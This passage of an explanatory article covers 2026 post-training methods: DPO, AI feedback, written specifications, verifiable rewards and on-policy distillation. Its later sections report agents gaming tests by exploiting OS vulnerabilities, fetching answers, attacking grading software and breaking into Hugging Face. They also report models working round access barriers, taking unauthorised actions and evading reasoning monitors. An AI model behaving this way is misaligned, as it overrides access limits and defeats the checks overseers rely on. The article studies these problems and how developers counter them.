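Song and colleagues propose a compromise called hybrid preference optimisation. It applies DPO's loss to existing comparisons and uses new responses from the policy only to measure the KL divergence. These responses need no labels or reward scores, so the method avoids a reward model but still has to generate text. It performed better than DPO in their experiments.

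DPO first spread through open models such as Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Mixtral-Instruct. Meta then chose it over PPO for Llama 3 in 2024, avoiding PPO's tightly coupled loop but keeping much of the surrounding work. Meta repeated its post-training over several rounds, collected comparisons of responses from its latest models, and used a reward model to select examples for supervised fine-tuning.

*DDO-RM* (2026) still describes DPO as a strong and widely used baseline. This is good evidence that DPO is popular in research, but weaker evidence that leading companies rely on it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.2, two large models from the same year, were both trained with reinforcement learning on newly generated responses, although that doesn't rule out DPO at another stage.

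## Rewards from AI judges and automatic tests

The rewards used to train DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came mainly from automatic checks rather than human comparisons. Whether RLHF is still the main alignment method in 2026 depends partly on whether such training counts as RLHF.

In the strict sense used so far, RLHF takes its reward from a model fitted to human comparisons. Systems papers often use the name for any reinforcement learning after pretraining. Zhao and colleagues, for example, presented PAT as a system for RLHF but tested it on maths problems. This looser use suits engineers because generating responses and moving weights work the same way whatever produces the reward. But it makes the popularity of RLHF software weak evidence of how much developers rely on human judgement.

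| Method | What produces the reward | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Strict RLHF | A model fitted to people's comparisons | Comparisons |
| AI feedback | A model's comparisons, or a reward model fitted to them | Principles, and often some comparisons |
| Generative reward model | A model that writes a critique and then a verdict | Comparisons to train it on, and criteria |
| Written specification | Grading and examples based on a document | The document, and decisions about hard cases |
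| Verifiable reward | A unit test, a known answer or another automatic check | Problems, source material and reports of failures |

Developers can combine these methods in one training run.

### AI feedback and constitutions

The simplest substitute for a human labeler is another language model that picks the better of two responses. Developers can train a reward model on its choices and leave the rest of the RLHF pipeline unchanged.

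Anthropic's constitutional AI uses this approach for harmlessness. A helpful model first answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. The new model then writes two responses to each prompt, and a judge model reads them together with a principle and gives a probability that each is better. Those probabilities become the labels. If the judge gives response A 80%, the reward model's loss is

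loss = −0.8 · log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.2 · log σ(r(B) − r(A))

which is lowest when A scores 1.39 more than B, because σ(1.39) is 0.8.

Anthropic trained its reward model on about 183,000 of these comparisons for harmlessness and about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. People therefore supplied more than 40% of the comparisons and also wrote the principles.

AI labels can work at least as well as human ones on standard tests. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, PPO scored higher with both AI-labeled datasets than with any of the three human-labeled ones. The datasets also contained different prompts and responses, so the labels may explain only part of the gap. When a single AI judge labels the data, its mistakes recur throughout, as do mistakes that human labelers share.

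### Judges that write out their reasoning

An ordinary reward model outputs only a number. A generative reward model writes a critique of the responses before it gives a verdict, which lets it work through a proof or look for a bug. In the usual training method, as Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *RM-OPD*, the model receives a prompt and two responses, and reinforcement learning rewards it when its verdict matches the label in the dataset. Two critiques with the same verdict earn the same reward, even if the reasoning in one is faulty.

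They also found that skills in different subjects can interfere with one another. The table shows how often a judge with 7 billion weights picked the right response as they added training data.

| Training data | Safety | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Maths | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Maths and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Maths, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

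The interference was fairly small, since the final judge beat the original in all three subjects. Su and colleagues reduced it by training a separate judge for each subject and combining them into one model. This raised the average score across eight benchmarks by about 5% compared with training on everything at once.

Scoring takes much more computation when the judge writes critiques. An ordinary reward model scores a finished response in one forward pass, whereas a 1,000-token critique takes about 1,000 passes, one after another. Comparing every pair in a group of eight responses requires 28 critiques. If each response has 500 tokens, the judge writes 28,000 tokens of critiques to evaluate 4,000 tokens of responses. Comparing each response with a single fixed one would need only eight critiques but would give less information.

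A judge can also score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn or lose points. Rubrics make the standard explicit, but they can favour long answers, which have more chances to satisfy a criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a correction for this in HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers. The correction deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,863 characters, so its score fell from 48.0 to 39.6. HealthBench is a test rather than a training reward, but training a policy on an uncorrected rubric would also encourage longer answers.

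### Training on a written specification

In constitutional AI, the written principles guide the judge. Developers can also train the model itself to understand and apply a document of principles. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company teaches the model its document, the Model Spec, through a large and varied set of examples of how the principles apply in real situations. It also trains the model on specific difficulties, such as recognising signs of a mental health problem or showing common sense when using tools.

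A document of principles can state a default and its exceptions, which pairwise choices can't. People still have to write the document and decide how it applies when two principles conflict.

OpenAI's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra follows restrictions better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, models working on office tasks met barriers such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way round them 64% of the time, and Astra 19%. OpenAI built the test after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on it. But OpenAI changed many things between the two models, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how much the Model Spec training contributed.

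Another of its tests changed only the written instructions. Models did office work, such as handling email and sales records, with and without a policy in their instructions on when to ask the user for approval. The table shows how often they caused harm, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
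| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy helped GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal but Astra only slightly, perhaps because Astra had already learned in training to be careful with such actions.

### Rewards from automatic tests

A verifiable reward comes from a program, which can compare the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known one or run the model's code against unit tests. The program needs no labeler or reward model, and it can give the same output the same score every time.

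Much of the work moves to writing problems and tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* treats a task as a problem, an environment to work in and a system for checking the result, and describes how AI agents build such tasks from software projects:

1. One agent checks that a project runs in a container, chooses a starting point in its history and designs a change to make. It specifies some checks that should fail before the change and pass afterwards, and others that should pass throughout.
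2. A second agent sets up the container and removes anything that would give away the solution.
3. Several agents attempt the task, and another inspects their work for errors in the tests and for ways to cheat.
4. If the inspection finds a problem, a repair agent fixes it and the task goes through the checks again.

The projects come from public code and from the work of DeepSeek's employees and outside partners, who volunteer to use the latest model and send back their sessions. Employees also report failures, which the company rebuilds as training tasks. Human feedback helps determine which tasks the model practises, and a program scores its attempts.

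V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 54.4% for the previous Flash model. DeepSeek attributes essentially all its post-training gains to better data and environments. The new model also had more weights and new pretraining, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of the post-training data and environments alone.

A programmed reward can also shape how a model works. DeepSeek's instructions to the model include an effort level b between 1 and 100, and the reward for each response includes a penalty for length:

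penalty = min(C, k(b) · ℓ / L), where k(b) = k₀ · e^(−(b − b_min)/τ)

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length, C is the largest penalty allowed, b_min is the lowest effort level used in training, and k₀ and τ are constants. If k₀ is 0.2, b_min and τ are both 25, and C is at least 0.4, the penalty for a response twice the reference length is 0.4 at effort 25 but only 0.02 at effort 100. The algorithm compares each response only with others at the same effort level, so low-effort answers aren't scored against longer ones.

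Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased the DeepSWE score from 66.0% to 74.2% and used about two and a half times as many tokens. Classic RLHF would have needed people to judge how much reasoning each request deserved, but here developers chose a formula, and users can choose the effort level.

### Gaming the tests

Like a reward model, a test is a proxy, and a policy can earn the reward without doing the task. DeepSeek often saw this during training. Some agents exploited recently disclosed flaws in the operating system, and some obtained answers through the service that supplied software packages. Others crashed their environments by deleting essential files, apparently by accident.

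DeepSeek restricts what each container can do and which network addresses it can reach, and it counts a crash as a failed attempt. For its coding evaluations, it also removed the projects' version histories, emptied caches and restricted internet access. Agents still looked for shortcuts, for instance by decompiling parts of Ubuntu Linux to find the vulnerabilities required for a security test.

Once developers notice an exploit in an automatic test, they can often correct the specific flaw that allows it, whereas a learned reward model's bias towards long answers has no single line of code to fix. But more capable agents also find more exploits.

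Another defence is to train the model not to cheat. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in training, and tested whether this training generalises to new situations. It took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a security benchmark, and planted a second copy of the answer in the software that ran the test. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that software in 55.4% of attempts at maximum effort. Astra made no such attack and solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI says that hard ExploitGym problems were also central to the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

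The result is encouraging but covers only two planted targets in one kind of task. The company also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Training against cheating is therefore safest when developers have ways to detect cheating besides reading the model's reasoning.

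### Whether solving problems counts as alignment

Training a language model with rewards from unit tests arguably counts as alignment. Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow its users' instructions. A user who asks for a working program is better served by a model that can write one, and unit tests check part of what that user wanted.

The tests usually don't check other behaviour, such as whether the model stayed within its instructions and described its work honestly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were more capable than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI found that they went beyond the user's intent more often in coding tasks, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, though the absolute rates were low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user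 wanted, and that it is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but over-optimisation against an AI judge would look like this.

Reinforcement learning is best classified as alignment or ability training by what the reward measures. Training on maths answers mainly improves ability. Penalising an agent for an unauthorised purchase is alignment, even if a program detects the purchase and the algorithm is the same. DeepSeek presents its post-training mainly as a way to bring out reasoning and agentic abilities, and its evaluations concentrate on those. Training on verifiable rewards may therefore have overtaken training on human comparisons as the main use of reinforcement learning without replacing everything RLHF did, such as teaching a model which of two correct answers is clearer or kinder.

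### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

The system cards that companies publish describe a model's training briefly and its safety tests at length. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) says that post-training aimed to make the model an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in Claude's constitution. Its summary of the training doesn't name RLHF, but it says elsewhere that crowd workers help improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

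Preference selection sounds like the comparisons used in RLHF, which is good evidence that Anthropic still collects them. But the company could use them to fit a reward model, train the policy directly with a method like DPO, check an AI judge or compare finished models. Only fitting a reward model would make the training RLHF in the strict sense.

According to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, published in July, the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to think before answering, and some of the training data comes from users, human trainers and researchers. The card's training summary doesn't mention RLHF. The Astra card, from September, describes reasoning training in the same terms.

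OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a European Union template, gives more detail about the people involved. OpenAI and its vendors create data for many kinds of tasks, and experienced professionals helped produce examples of real office work. The company may also use conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, subject to users' privacy settings. Some of the training data was synthetic text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If those models were trained on human comparisons, some of the labelers' preferences could reach Astra through that text.

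These documents list the components of training but not how many human comparisons the companies collected, which algorithm used them, or what share of the reward came from people, from AI judges and from automatic tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out in November, so the companies' practices may have changed since.

The companies' disclosures indicate that human preferences still play some part in training leading models and that reinforcement learning is central to that training. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether strict RLHF is still the main method, and a summary that doesn't mention RLHF is only weak evidence that a company has stopped using it.

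### DeepSeek's recipe

DeepSeek discloses much more. It first fine-tuned V4.1-Flash on examples, then used reinforcement learning on tasks its agents built, and finally used on-policy distillation to combine the abilities of more than 40 teacher models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes no reward model trained on human comparisons, although it refers readers to the DeepSeek-V4 recipe for its standard methods.

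In the reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek trained separate versions of the model with different agent software, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. It then merged the versions' weights and started new runs from the result, which let several runs improve the model in parallel. The company reports further gains in performance and token efficiency.

### How on-policy distillation works

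Ordinary distillation trains a student model on text that a teacher model wrote. Like SFT, it does not train the student to continue from its own mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a classic result in imitation learning that, in the worst case, the total error from such mistakes grows with the square of the length of the output.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher reads it. At each position, the teacher gives the probabilities it would have assigned to the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. A common objective is to minimise the average of

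Σ_t KL(π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(· | x, y_<t))

Here π is the student, π_T is the teacher, x is the prompt and y_<t is the response before token t. Suppose that at one position the student gives "add" 60% and "subtract" 40%, while the teacher gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is

0.6 · log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.8) ≈ 0.38

A version that needs less compute uses only the token the student wrote, with log(π_T/π) as its advantage. In the example, "add" gets −1.10 and "subtract" gets 0.69, so training makes "add" less likely and "subtract" more likely. But a negative advantage doesn't identify a better token, so if the student almost never writes the token to which the teacher gives the highest probability, it gets little direct help in finding it.

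DeepSeek uses the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which avoids this problem but produces far more data. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per number, storing all the probabilities for a 16,000-token response would take about 4.1 gigabytes, whereas a reward model would produce one number for the whole response.

Distillation is attractive mainly because the teacher's detailed signal can show which step went wrong. GRPO can't do this, and PPO can do it only with a critic. Distillation also lets developers train a separate specialist in each subject and then combine them, without balancing many kinds of reward in one run.

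### Where distillation falls short

A teacher model gives poor guidance on text it misinterprets. Song and Zheng note that even a capable teacher can mislead a student when it has to continue from the student's error. The strongest teacher may also not be the best choice. In experiments on distillation during pretraining, stronger teachers improved a student of fixed size up to a point, beyond which they made the student worse.

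Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested how distilled models perform beyond the tasks they train on. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models with 8 billion weights on three sets of maths problems, then distilled each trained model (the teacher) into a fresh copy of the original model (the student). On tests similar to the training problems, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On harder competition problems, the students scored an average of 8.6 percentage points below the original model, and the teachers scored 11.4 points below it.

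The way the researchers grouped the tests probably exaggerates the teachers' loss. They counted a test as similar to the training problems only if every teacher kept more than 97% of the original model's score, so any test on which a teacher did badly went into the other group. A more convincing second experiment used a 32-billion-weight teacher that was generally better than the original model, including on the harder problems. Its students reached 99% of its scores on the tests similar to the training problems but scored 3.0 points below the original model on the others.

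Distilling two skills also didn't ensure that the student could use them together. A student that learned from one teacher for coding and another for long documents improved on separate tests of those skills. But on coding tasks with long documents, it did about as well as the original model and worse than either teacher.

Wang and colleagues eliminated the losses on unfamiliar problems by combining a better teacher with broader training data. Distillation from several teachers also did less damage than reinforcement learning on the same mixture of tasks, with an average loss of 11.2 points compared with 15.7. DeepSeek's final stage covers all the subjects it trains for, so its losses may be smaller than in these experiments with narrow data. A model that matches its teachers on the training tasks could still have lost untested abilities.

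### The workload compared with classic RLHF

| | Classic RLHF | Reinforcement learning on agent tasks | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Policy, critic, reference model, reward model | Policy, and a reference model if there is a KL penalty | Student and one or more teachers |
| Length | Often a few hundred tokens | Up to a million tokens, including text from tools | Depends on the tasks |
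| Scoring | One forward pass each through three models | Running tests on the finished work | One forward pass through a teacher |
| CPU environments | None | One or more containers for each attempt | Needed for agent tasks |

Removing the critic and the reward model frees memory, but long attempts use more of it for the KV cache. By the earlier count, the cache of an older model with 7 billion weights takes about half a megabyte per token, or more than 500 gigabytes for a million tokens. DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash to store the main part of its cache in 890 bytes per token, or less than a gigabyte for a million tokens. There is also still a long tail of attempts that run much longer than the rest.

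The largest new burden is running the environments. Classic RLHF needs only text, but a coding agent needs a computer with the right files, programs and services, and training V4.1-Flash required millions of these sandboxes at once. DeepSeek raised the number of containers that one machine can run from roughly 1,000 to more than 2,500, which cuts the number of machines needed for a million containers from about 1,000 to about 400.

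A single central scheduler would have become a bottleneck, so DeepSeek runs several schedulers that don't coordinate. Each places containers using recent measurements of how busy the machines are. Two schedulers may pick the same machine, so every machine rejects new containers once it passes a safe limit.

The containers run outside the pool of GPUs. If another job takes the GPUs, the system can pause the agents, save their state and resume them later, which matters when an attempt lasts for hours. An RLHF run interrupted partway through a batch of chat responses has much less to save.

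Distillation brings back the problem of holding many large models. If all 40 teachers had 552 billion weights, like the student's main network, they would take up about 44 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Each response needs only the teacher for its subject, so the system can load teachers as required, and DeepSeek reports that switching between them adds almost no overhead. The teachers can also differ in design from the student and from one another, so the infrastructure has to support several kinds of model in one run. In classic RLHF, the four models could all be versions of the same network.
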